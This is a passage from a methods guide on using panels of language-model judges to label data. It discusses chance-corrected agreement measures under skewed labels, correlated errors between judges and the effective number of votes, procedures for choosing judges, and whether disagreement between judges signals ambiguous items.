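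Alpha is more flexible because it can handle missing votes and lets the team define how far apart two labels are. It uses whatever pairs of votes each item has and ignores items with only one vote. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which four observers rate 12 units from 1 to 5 and 7 of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the ratings are treated as unrelated categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. A team should choose the distance before it sees the results, since the same votes can produce any of these values.

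James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, largely agree on which measure fits which design:

| Votes | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two judges, unordered categories, no missing votes | Cohen's kappa |
| Three or more judges, unordered categories, equal number of votes per item | Fleiss' kappa |
| Any number of judges, some votes missing | Krippendorff's alpha |
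| Two judges, ordered scores | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or alpha |
| Three or more judges, ordered scores | Alpha with a distance for ranks or numbers |

Alpha can be calculated when votes are missing, but the gaps can still affect the result. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) had five judges sort 6,675 prompts from eight safety test sets by whether they asked for working code or for an explanation. A provider's content filter blocked one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on 123 prompts, 115 of them from a single test set. Young and Moody calculated Fleiss' kappa on the other 6,552 prompts. Alpha would have kept the other four judges' votes on the blocked prompts, but with either measure, it is unknown how GPT-OSS-120B would have voted on them.

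### When one label dominates

Now suppose A receives 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 votes. Six pairs are unanimous and two split 4–1, so raw agreement rises to (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6) / 8 = 0.90. But A now has 38 of the 40 votes, and two random votes match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ −0.05. The judges agree more often than in the earlier example, but their agreement is now slightly below the level expected by chance.

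This happens because kappa depends on whether the judges use the rare label on the same items. The two B votes here are on different pairs. If both had been on the same pair, raw agreement would be 0.925 and kappa 0.21. If all five judges had chosen B on one pair and A on the other seven, kappa would be 1. When no item has more than one vote for the rare label, Fleiss' kappa is always −*q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is that label's share of all votes. With *q* = 0.05 it is about −0.05, however large the dataset.

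Four of the test sets used by Young and Moody consist almost entirely of requests for code, and they show the same pattern.

| Test set | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MalwareBench | 0.989 | −0.006 |
| RMCBench | 0.975 | −0.012 |
| ASTRA | 0.925 | −0.020 |
| RedCode | 0.850 | −0.081 |
| All eight sets together | 0.904 | 0.767 |

On RedCode, the judges were unanimous on 100 prompts and split 4–1 on 60, so "explanation" received 60 of 800 votes and the formula above gives a kappa of −0.081. Young and Moody call kappa uninformative on these four sets and summarize them with raw agreement instead. That is reasonable here because kappa was between 0.66 and 0.91 on the three larger sets with plenty of both labels, so the judges can evidently distinguish the two labels. Without those three sets, the high agreement could also come from judges that answer "code" to nearly everything.

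*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the effect also appears with less extreme imbalance, becoming visible once one label covers more than about 60% of items. It can also occur with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a paper on extracting the reasoning from legal judgments, weighted kappa was −0.11 for one quality score, even though the ratings matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point.

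For pairwise preferences, the imbalance can come from how the responses are named. If A always stands for the same model's response, A will get most of the votes when that model is better. Swapping the names in half of the eight lopsided pairs could change the votes for A to 5, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0, 4 and 1. A then has half the votes, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80, although the judges' preferences are the same as before. Assigning the names at random avoids the problem, but only if the names are arbitrary, which labels like "safe" and "unsafe" are not.

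Some researchers switch to measures that are less sensitive to imbalance. For two labels, *PABAK* (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) sets chance agreement at one half, and *Gwet's AC1* sets it at 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is one label's share of all votes. For the lopsided votes, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both alongside raw agreement and leaves out kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed. Both measures can be misleadingly high when the judges choose the common label by default, and under AC1, chance agreement falls towards zero as one label's share of the votes nears 100%.

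Agreement for each label is more revealing. Shankar and Bangdiwala trace the idea to Cicchetti and Feinstein, who proposed separate figures for positive and negative decisions. For a panel, the figure for a label is how often a vote for it matches another judge's vote on the same item. In the earlier, more mixed example, agreement is 82% for A and 58% for B. For the lopsided votes, it is 95% for A and 0% for B, because no two judges chose B for the same item.

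When one label dominates, a team should report how many votes each label received, raw agreement, agreement for each label, and kappa or alpha with a confidence interval. With many categories, the overall value may not reveal a skewed one, so *Measuring agreement among several raters* advises checking kappa for each category. A common way to get the confidence interval is to recalculate the measure on thousands of random resamples of the items. For the full pool of prompts, Young and Moody obtained an interval from 0.755 to 0.777.

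The interval will be wide if only a few items have the rare label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, three people coded 100 texts for each political science task. In four tasks with fewer than 14% positive labels, raw agreement was above 85% but alpha was below 0.45, and changing a single label could have shifted alpha sharply. Adding items likely to have the rare label makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then describes the enriched sample, not the original data.

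### Safety judges with high overlap and near-zero alpha

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six judges: Claude Haiku 4.5, Command A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 queries that asked for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as whether someone should get a credit card, and 56 queries about more obvious harms such as violence. The team used Google Translate to put the exchanges into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. Each judge then answered yes or no on six criteria. These are the results for English, with alpha first and the average overlap between judges (raw agreement) in brackets:

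| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar harms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Warnings | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Explanation | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

Overlap on helpfulness was almost the same for advice and violence queries, but alpha was four times as high for violence, where both answers were common. Refusals of advice queries were so rare that alpha was barely stable. It was 0.60 in Arabic with 99.8% overlap and 0.05 in Telugu with 99.2%. For the safety of advice, alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, with overlaps of 74% to 79%. The published French and Farsi rows for advice queries are identical on all six criteria, so one is probably a copying error.

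Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly attribute the gap between overlap and alpha to judges giving the same dominant label. That explains the helpfulness and refusal results well, but the safety result also arose because Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe while the other judges mostly called it safe. Averaged over the languages, Haiku matched another judge on only 45% of responses. Without Haiku, the panel's average overlap would rise from about 77% to about 93%.

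Dropping Haiku might still be a mistake. The judges' prompt listed advice in regulated fields, where bad guidance can do damage, as an example of unsafe content, so Haiku may have followed the written definition more closely than the other judges. The study has no reference labels to show whether it did. A team that finds a low alpha should compare how often each judge uses each label, because one judge with a different threshold calls for a different response than scattered disagreements.

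### Eight judges and the use of "tie"

A third label gives judges another way to differ. In *LLMAdBench*, eight judges compared pairs of chatbot responses that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They answered six questions about each pair with "A", "B" or "Tie". *LLMAdBench* reports Cohen's kappa across all 28 pairs of judges. When the advertisement was marked "sponsored", kappa averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.27 to 0.58, with raw agreement of 65%. When it was unmarked, kappa averaged 0.38.

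The judges differed greatly in how often they chose "Tie" when asked which version better preserved the usefulness of the rest of the answer. With labelled advertisements, GPT-5.4 chose "Tie" in 0.8% of comparisons and Llama 4 Maverick in 72%. With unlabelled ones, the rates ranged from 3% for GPT-5.4 to 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On overall preference, no judge exceeded 5%. The prompt told the judges to choose "Tie" if the versions were equally good, if the difference was minor or if they were uncertain. Two judges could therefore detect the same small difference and still vote differently. A team can test for this by recalculating agreement on the comparisons where both judges chose a version, though these will tend to be easier.

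Combining the eight votes by majority didn't help much. The majority matched the human answer on 47.9% of questions with labelled advertisements and 50.4% with unlabelled ones, compared with 48.1% and 50.3% for the best single judge. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on the human answers, reached 50.5% and 55.8%. The benchmark has only one person's answer per question, so even an excellent judge would not match every answer. Still, the lack of a clear gain suggests that the judges shared many errors, which lowers a panel's effective number of votes.

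### Why no kappa value proves the labels correct

Many papers interpret kappa using a scale by Landis and Koch, on which values above 0.61 count as "substantial". Caban objects that the scale was meant for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI judges. He proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where scores decide whether a system is deployed. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement. He picked the papers to cover known problems, so they may not represent the field.

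But a stricter threshold can't show that labels are correct, because kappa and alpha are calculated from the votes alone. If five judges always prefer the longer answer, they will agree perfectly, and kappa will be 1 even when the shorter answer is better. The near-unanimous labels for RMCBench fall below every threshold, yet they may all be correct.

Even within a single study, higher agreement doesn't reliably mean better labels. For labelled advertisements in *LLMAdBench*, the judges agreed most about which advertisement was easier to notice (average kappa 0.57) and less about which version read more smoothly (0.45). But they matched the human answers less often on the first question (49% on average) than on the second (54%).

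Replacing the whole panel is a harder test. Young and Moody compared their labels with those from an earlier panel that shared no judges with theirs. On the 3,031 prompts that both panels assigned to a category, Cohen's kappa between the two sets of majority labels was 0.952. They take this as evidence that the distinction between code and explanation is real, and it does show that the labels hardly depend on the particular judges. However, both panels used the same instructions and eight examples. If those examples were misleading, or if language models generally misread a certain kind of request, both panels would make the same mistake, and only reference labels from another source could reveal it.

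## Choosing judges whose errors differ

Pooling votes improves labels only if the judges make different mistakes. Judges from different companies often make the same ones, so a team has to measure the overlap before it chooses a panel.

### The jury theorem and its assumption

The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematical case for pooling votes in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter picks the right one with the same probability *p*. If *p* is above one half and the voters err independently, a majority vote is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With *p* = 0.7, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with 25.

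Independence is a strong condition because it requires that, given the correct answer, learning that one judge got the item wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. If nine judges all fail on the same 30% of items, their majority vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes, and the correlation between the judges' errors shows where. Suppose that two judges are each wrong on 30% of items. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of items. If they are in fact both wrong on 17.4%, the correlation is

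(0.174 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4

It would be 1 if they always failed together.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey sampling turns these correlations into a number of votes. Write 1 when a judge is wrong on an item and 0 when it is right. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation ρ, the share of *k* judges that are wrong has variance

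(σ² / *k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

For *n* independent judges, the variance would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

In practice, ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. For the nine judges that Kohli tested, it was 0.391 on one dataset, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As *k* grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this average correlation can exceed about 2.6 votes.

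| Judges | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.68 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.55 |
| 21 | 4.20 | 2.38 | 1.62 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.56 | 1.67 |

The formula describes how much averaging reduces noise in the votes, but not how accurate the judges are, so a panel with few effective votes may still be worth having. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels e-commerce data with 21 judge configurations, reports an average correlation of 0.36 and only about 2.6 effective votes, yet the panel beat each of its members.

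### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli's own panel did worse. Its judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They labelled 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI, split equally between low, medium and high human disagreement. A vote counted as an error if it differed from the majority label of the 100 annotators. The judges also compared 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one response is known to be better.

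Kohli used a simulation to estimate what independent judges would have achieved. For each judge, Kohli recorded how often it gave each label to items with a given correct label, separately for the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation then drew each judge's votes at random from those frequencies. The simulated judges were as accurate as the real ones, but their errors were related only through the difficulty of the items.

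| | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On ChaosNLI, the panel fell about 8 to 22 points short of independent voting. The best single judge beat the panel on SNLI, αNLI and RewardBench and nearly tied with it on MNLI. This comparison somewhat favours the single judge, because the best judge again changed with the dataset. It was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench but Qwen3-32B on MNLI.

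Unanimous votes were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, but their shared label differed from the human majority on 9% of those. The figure would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent.

Using judges from different developers helped very little. The panel had two pairs of judges from the same family, with correlations of 0.437 (OpenAI) and 0.435 (Meta), while pairs from different families averaged 0.389. The three highest correlations were all between judges from different families: 0.603 for Claude and Gemini, 0.588 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.564 for Mistral and DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

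Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number of votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456, cut the effective number of votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli suggests that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, which is plausible but untested. A team that wants written reasons for tracing disagreements should therefore check in its pilot how asking for them affects the correlations.

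Kohli's nine models all date from 2024 or 2025, but a larger pool that included newer models was worth slightly fewer votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the calculation with 32 models from ten companies, including some older models as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3. The 32 judges were worth 1.97 votes on MNLI, 2.23 on SNLI and 2.00 on αNLI. Their majority beat the best single judge only on SNLI.

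### Why better models overlap more

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had already found a reason to doubt that progress would help. They used answers from two public leaderboards to study multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, which covered 71 models, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

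Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since a well-written wrong option attracts many test-takers, but it also varied with the models. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 7 points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 points more often on Helm. A shared architecture added 8 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. A team that picks the strongest model from each company will therefore tend to pick models whose errors overlap.

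Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

A judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself. Adding a second judge with the same misconception makes the wrong mark look better supported.

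### When the shared answer may not be an error

These correlations on ChaosNLI count every label that differs from the human majority as an error, which is doubtful for ambiguous items. Annotators split 50 to 50 on the parachute item, for example, so it is not useful to say that judges that all pick the same side have made a shared mistake.

Kohli's data give this objection some support. On 51 of the MNLI items, none of the nine judges chose the majority label. Of those items, 36 were in the third with the most human disagreement, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. Kohli also simulated human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the human label distribution. These draws are independent, yet the formula yields only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, because many draws miss the majority label at once on a divisive item. So part of what the formula counts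 as dependence is ambiguity, and even nine ideal judges could not have scored nine effective votes on these items.

The objection doesn't explain everything, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where one response is known to be better, they were worth 1.99.

Li and colleagues answer the objection more directly by comparing each vote with the full distribution of human labels instead of the majority label. If annotators split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels, votes for the second and third labels both count as errors against the majority, but they depart from the human answers in different directions. Li and colleagues use this comparison to calculate two more effective sizes for the same 32 judges.

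| What the size is based on | MNLI | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors against the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Distance from the human label distribution | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The distance-based size is the easiest to interpret. For each item, Li and colleagues summed the squared differences between the panel's vote shares and the human shares. This sum averaged 0.197 over the MNLI items. One randomly chosen annotator's label would have an expected error equal to the Gini impurity of the human labels, which averages about 0.454, and the pooled labels of *m* annotators would have an expected error of 0.454/*m*. The panel's vote shares are therefore about as close to the human distribution as those of 0.454 / 0.197 = 2.3 annotators.

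A panel may be worth only a few human annotators even when every judge is good at choosing the majority label. Suppose that people split 60 to 40 on an item and all the judges choose the more popular label. The panel's split is then 100 to 0, and its squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. One random annotator has an expected squared error of 0.48, so on this item the panel is worth 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5 people.

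The variety-based size uses nearly the same formula as the effective number of votes, but with squared correlations between the judges' deviations. On MNLI, the mean square was 0.212, which gives 32 / (1 + 31 × 0.212) ≈ 4.2. Squaring shrinks moderate correlations and removes their sign, which matters when votes are averaged. For example, two panels of four judges might label items on which people split 50 to 50. In the first panel, judges 1 and 2 always agree, as do judges 3 and 4. In the second, the judges within each pair always disagree. Both panels can have a variety of 2, but the second always splits 2–2, exactly matching the human distribution, while the first is often unanimous.

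Variety also doesn't measure how much each judge differs from people. On αNLI, more varied panels were only slightly more likely to be close to the human distribution, with rank correlations of 0.22 to 0.42 at the panel sizes that Li and colleagues compared.

The right size depends on what the labels are for. A team that records hard labels should look at errors against the majority or another trusted reference, and a team that wants soft labels should look at distance from the human distribution. Variety is mainly useful for spotting redundant candidates. When the target is soft labels, ambiguity no longer counts against the panel, but the benefit of adding judges still levels off. Li and colleagues project that unlimited further judges of the same kind would raise the distance-based sizes to only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a different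 panel of 32 judges was worth 1.49 people by distance.

### Which judges to combine

If judges erred independently, choosing them would be simple. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that for true-or-false questions the best panel of *k* independent models consists of the *k* most accurate. They also prove that with correlated errors, a panel's error rate cannot fall to zero, even with unlimited models and the best possible way of combining them. When all models have accuracy α and every pair has correlation ρ, the lowest reachable error rate is

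Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here, ρ is the correlation between underlying tendencies to err, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. On medical exam questions, it averaged 0.55 across 12 models. With that value and an accuracy of 80%, the formula gives an error rate of about 13%.

To choose a panel, Turkmen and colleagues start with the most accurate model, then repeatedly add the model whose answers add the most information about the correct label, given the answers of those already chosen. On the medical questions, this produced a panel of GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average error rate on held-out questions was 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a panel of the five most accurate models, four of which were from OpenAI. This small improvement adds no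 cost per item.

A rival method that penalized models for giving similar answers did slightly worse than choosing them by accuracy, with an error rate of around 17.3%. It chose Llama 3.1 8B second and GPT-4.1-nano third, though each answered only about two thirds of the questions correctly. A weak judge easily looks different from the others. For example, the errors of a judge that guesses at random are nearly uncorrelated with those of any other judge, so adding it raises the effective number of votes but makes the labels worse.

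Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, found this problem across three question-answering benchmarks, where one common measure of diversity was almost perfectly correlated with low average accuracy (0.97 to 0.99). Votes of three models beat the strongest of the three in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of the possible combinations, respectively. Similarly, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median of several judges' scores did not clearly beat the best judge on any of seven datasets, even with stronger models.

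Carefully replacing one or two judges can still improve a panel. Li and colleagues evaluated every possible panel of five and seven judges from their pool of 32, on the three parts of ChaosNLI and the toxicity comments. In all eight cases, some panel was both more accurate and more varied than the panel made up of the most accurate individual judges. Replacing at most two members of that panel was enough to raise variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and it brought the vote shares closer to the human distribution in every case.

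On MNLI, for example, the five most accurate judges were Kimi K3, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, o4-mini and Qwen3.7-plus. Replacing Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.7-plus with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the majority's accuracy from 73.25% to 74.05%, even though the replacements ranked 18th and 24th in individual accuracy. The original panel had three models from one developer, and removing one of them did little harm.

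These accuracy gains are fragile. Li and colleagues chose and scored the panels on the same items, and 0.8 points is only eight items out of 1,000. There are 3,645 panels of five within two swaps of the original, so some will score higher by luck. When they repeated the search on the full ChaosNLI datasets with six of the models replaced, the accuracy gain shrank to between 0.03 and 0.26 points, while variety still rose by 23% to 48%. The swaps reliably removed redundancy, but a team shouldn't expect them to visibly improve its hard labels.

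Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably make a panel less redundant. Limiting random nine-judge panels to one model per company left median variety unchanged on MNLI and raised it by about 2% on SNLI and αNLI. Model family mattered more in other studies. Turkmen and colleagues report correlations of 0.7–0.8 within families and 0.4–0.5 between them on the medical questions, and *SynthAVE* reports 0.53 and 0.34. The effect of family probably depends on the task, so it is worth measuring on the data a team has to label.

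### Measuring overlap without reference labels

Measuring how judges' errors correlate requires reference labels, which many projects lack at the start. The rate at which judges agree is not a substitute, because two excellent judges agree on nearly everything even if their errors are unrelated. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (2026) describes a method intended to separate agreement due to accuracy from agreement due to shared errors, using only the votes. In the article's example, eight of ten judges call a passage relevant to a question. Those votes are strong evidence if the judges reached them independently, but much weaker evidence if they share a blind spot.

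*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives each judge a reliability and each pair of judges a coupling. The coupling is high when the two vote together more often than their reliabilities predict. The method starts with rough guesses for the labels, estimates reliabilities and couplings from them, uses those estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats. With ten judges from four developers, it was 7 to 10 points more accurate than a weighted majority vote on relevance, toxicity and summaries. This is a better result than Kohli's experience with cleverer ways of combining votes would suggest.

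The couplings are the useful part for choosing judges, since they show which judges mostly repeat each other. Amazon Science recommends treating diversity as a statistical property of the votes and mixing model families only where that changes the errors. Ten judges form 45 pairs, so estimating the couplings takes a lot of data. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task for their main results. Like kappa, the couplings can't reveal an error that the whole panel shares.

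### A selection procedure

A small set of reference labels is therefore worth its cost. With one, a team can choose its panel in six steps:

1. Draw a pilot sample from the data to be labelled and get reference labels for it, with several human labels per item if ambiguity is likely.
2. Run more candidates than the panel needs, in the exact configurations planned for the full job.
3. Drop candidates that are too inaccurate to be useful.
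4. Calculate the error correlation for every pair of the remaining candidates.
5. Start with the most accurate judge and add the one that most improves the panel's accuracy, leaving out judges that mostly repeat a stronger member.
6. Stop when another judge no longer helps on pilot items that played no part in the selection.

Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes stabilised after 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of the items. A judge that errs on 5% of items makes only 15 errors in a pilot of 300, too few for a reliable correlation. Easy tasks therefore need larger pilots, or pilots with hard items added. Recalculating the correlations on only the items where people largely agreed also helps avoid mistaking ambiguity for shared error.

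Candidate judges should come from several developers even if family turns out to matter little, particularly when the items are language model outputs. *Who Judges Matters* found that judges from all four families it tested favoured answers from their own family, so the mix of families on a panel can change its pairwise verdicts.

Measuring the correlations between judges can show that a sensible-looking panel is a poor choice. In Kohli's MNLI data, the correlations between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were 0.60, 0.59 and 0.52, so the three together would be worth about 1.4 votes. Gemini and Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so those two would be worth 1.7. All four judges had similar accuracy, between 65% and 68%. Removing Gemini from the full panel of nine raised the accuracy of the majority vote by 1.3 points, and removing any of five other judges also raised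 it. A removal should always pass this accuracy check, because low correlation may only mean that a judge is weak.

The gains from adding judges usually level off early. Kohli found that five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as nine. *RoPoLL* (2026), which draws on a pool of 13 judges, reports that the gains level off at about three. An odd number of judges avoids ties when there are two labels.

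The effective number of votes shouldn't be the only stopping rule, because it can miss a useful addition. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one judge's vote on programming tasks with another kind of evidence, such as the result of running the code's tests. The effective number of votes barely changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 points on the items that the panel had decided by a single vote, the only items that replacing one vote can affect. So before adding another model, a team should check whether a test, a calculation or a lookup could settle its closest votes.

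The last step is to compare the finished panel with its best member on the pilot items that weren't used to select the judges. If the panel is no more accurate, the only reason to pay for the other judges is the information in their disagreements.

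## Whether disagreement between judges marks ambiguous items

Paying for several judges is worthwhile if they disagree on ambiguous items. A team could then sort its dataset by disagreement and read the most contested items to find problems in its codebook, without reviewing the whole dataset.

AI judges can split on a clear item or agree on an ambiguous one. Nearly everyone gave ChaosNLI's headphones item the same label, so a 5–4 vote by the judges would wrongly mark it as ambiguous. The parachute item divides people evenly, but if all nine judges chose "entailment", a team that reviewed only split votes would never look at it.

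Testing whether disagreement between judges marks ambiguous items requires a measure of ambiguity that doesn't come from the judges. Researchers usually use disagreement between people, which is an imperfect substitute because people also make mistakes. If disagreement between judges does mark ambiguity, judges should split more often on the items that divide people, and most split votes should fall on those items. The second condition is harder to meet because clear items usually outnumber ambiguous ones, so even a low rate of splits on clear items can produce many of the split votes.

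### Fourteen political science tasks

The best evidence that disagreement between judges marks ambiguous items comes from Nakamura and colleagues. They took 13 articles from three leading political science journals and added one on whether United Nations speeches treat climate change as a security issue, a concept that is probably rare in training data. For each article, they chose one concept, such as negative campaigning or gun control, and drew 100 texts at random from the original material. With GPT-5.5's help, they drafted a codebook from each article's description of its categories, then checked and revised it.

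Three people and 13 models labelled every text "yes" or "no" under the same codebook. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The people worked alone because discussing hard cases would have given them information that the models lacked.

Agreement among the three human coders varied widely across tasks. Alpha was 0.87 for negative campaigning but −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament, where the coders had to decide, for example, whether routine thanks and praise for a colleague counted. The team grouped the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven with an alpha below it, then compared the models' Gini impurity on texts where the coders were unanimous with their impurity on texts where the coders disagreed.

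| Tasks | Texts with people unanimous / split | Models' mean Gini impurity, people unanimous | Models' mean Gini impurity, people split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher human agreement | 565 / 135 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Lower human agreement | 440 / 260 | 0.085 | 0.239 |

With 13 judges, a single dissenting vote gives a Gini impurity of 0.14 and an 11–2 split gives 0.26. On texts that divided people, the judges' average disagreement was about equal to an 11–2 split. On the other texts, it was about half that of a single dissenting vote.

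The models also matched individual people about as well as the people matched each other. In the tasks with higher human agreement, alpha between pairs of people averaged 0.61, and alpha between each model and individual people was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except Mistral 7B. When two people agreed on a text, the average model matched the third person 89% of the time, compared with only 66% when the two disagreed.

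These results meet the first condition well and the second only partly. Multiplying the averages in the table by the numbers of texts shows that about 45% of the disagreement between models fell on texts where the three human coders had agreed. Some of those texts may be ambiguous too, because three coders are too few to detect ambiguity reliably. If 80% of people would choose "yes" for a text, three people picked at random will still all agree 52% of the time.

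Nakamura and colleagues therefore recruited 165 crowd workers. Each worker labelled texts from one task, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The workers also disagreed more on the texts with the least model agreement, where their Gini impurity averaged 0.38, than on those with the most, where it averaged 0.24. Their labels were noisier than the models', with an average alpha of 0.20 with the three original coders, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts.

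A text can also be difficult without being ambiguous, for instance if labelling it takes specialist knowledge. To check this, five political scientists with relevant expertise each labelled the 20 texts selected from one of two tasks, climate security and fiscal policy. They agreed 93% of the time on the texts with the most model agreement and 60% on those with the least, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, so expertise evidently didn't settle these cases. The three original coders had the same two rates, splitting on 2 of the 20 texts with the most model agreement and 12 of the 20 with the least. But these are only 40 texts from the extremes of two tasks, and the crowd workers' agreement was no lower on the texts with the least model agreement than on those with the most.

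Labels from six of seven open models also varied significantly more across prompts on texts that people disagreed about. The team divided its prompt into six parts, such as the topic definition and the classification rules, and ran each model with all 64 combinations of keeping or dropping each part. In the tasks with higher human agreement, the Gini impurity of GPT-OSS-20B's labels across the 64 prompts was 0.041 on texts where people agreed and 0.165 where they disagreed. Mistral 7B's labels were unstable on both kinds of text (0.186 and 0.173), so their instability did not indicate which texts were ambiguous.

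The design has several weaknesses. The three coders also wrote the paper, so they shared an academic background and knew what they hoped to find. They had no training on the tasks, and some of their disagreement may come from the codebooks, which were reconstructed from short published descriptions. GPT-5.5 helped write those codebooks and was also one of the judges.

A follow-up that used codebooks written by other researchers addresses some of these problems. Two of its tasks had labels from several of the original coders, so the team could measure in each task how much the models' Gini impurity differed between texts the coders agreed on and texts they disagreed on.

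| Task | Gap using the authors' labels | Gap using the original coders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nostalgic rhetoric, two categories | 0.227 | 0.141 |
| Policy texts, three categories | 0.148 | 0.088 |

The signal is still present with independent coders but is about 40% weaker, and the last figure is not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). The groups of coders also differed in size, which may explain some of the drop.

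### A weaker link on ChaosNLI

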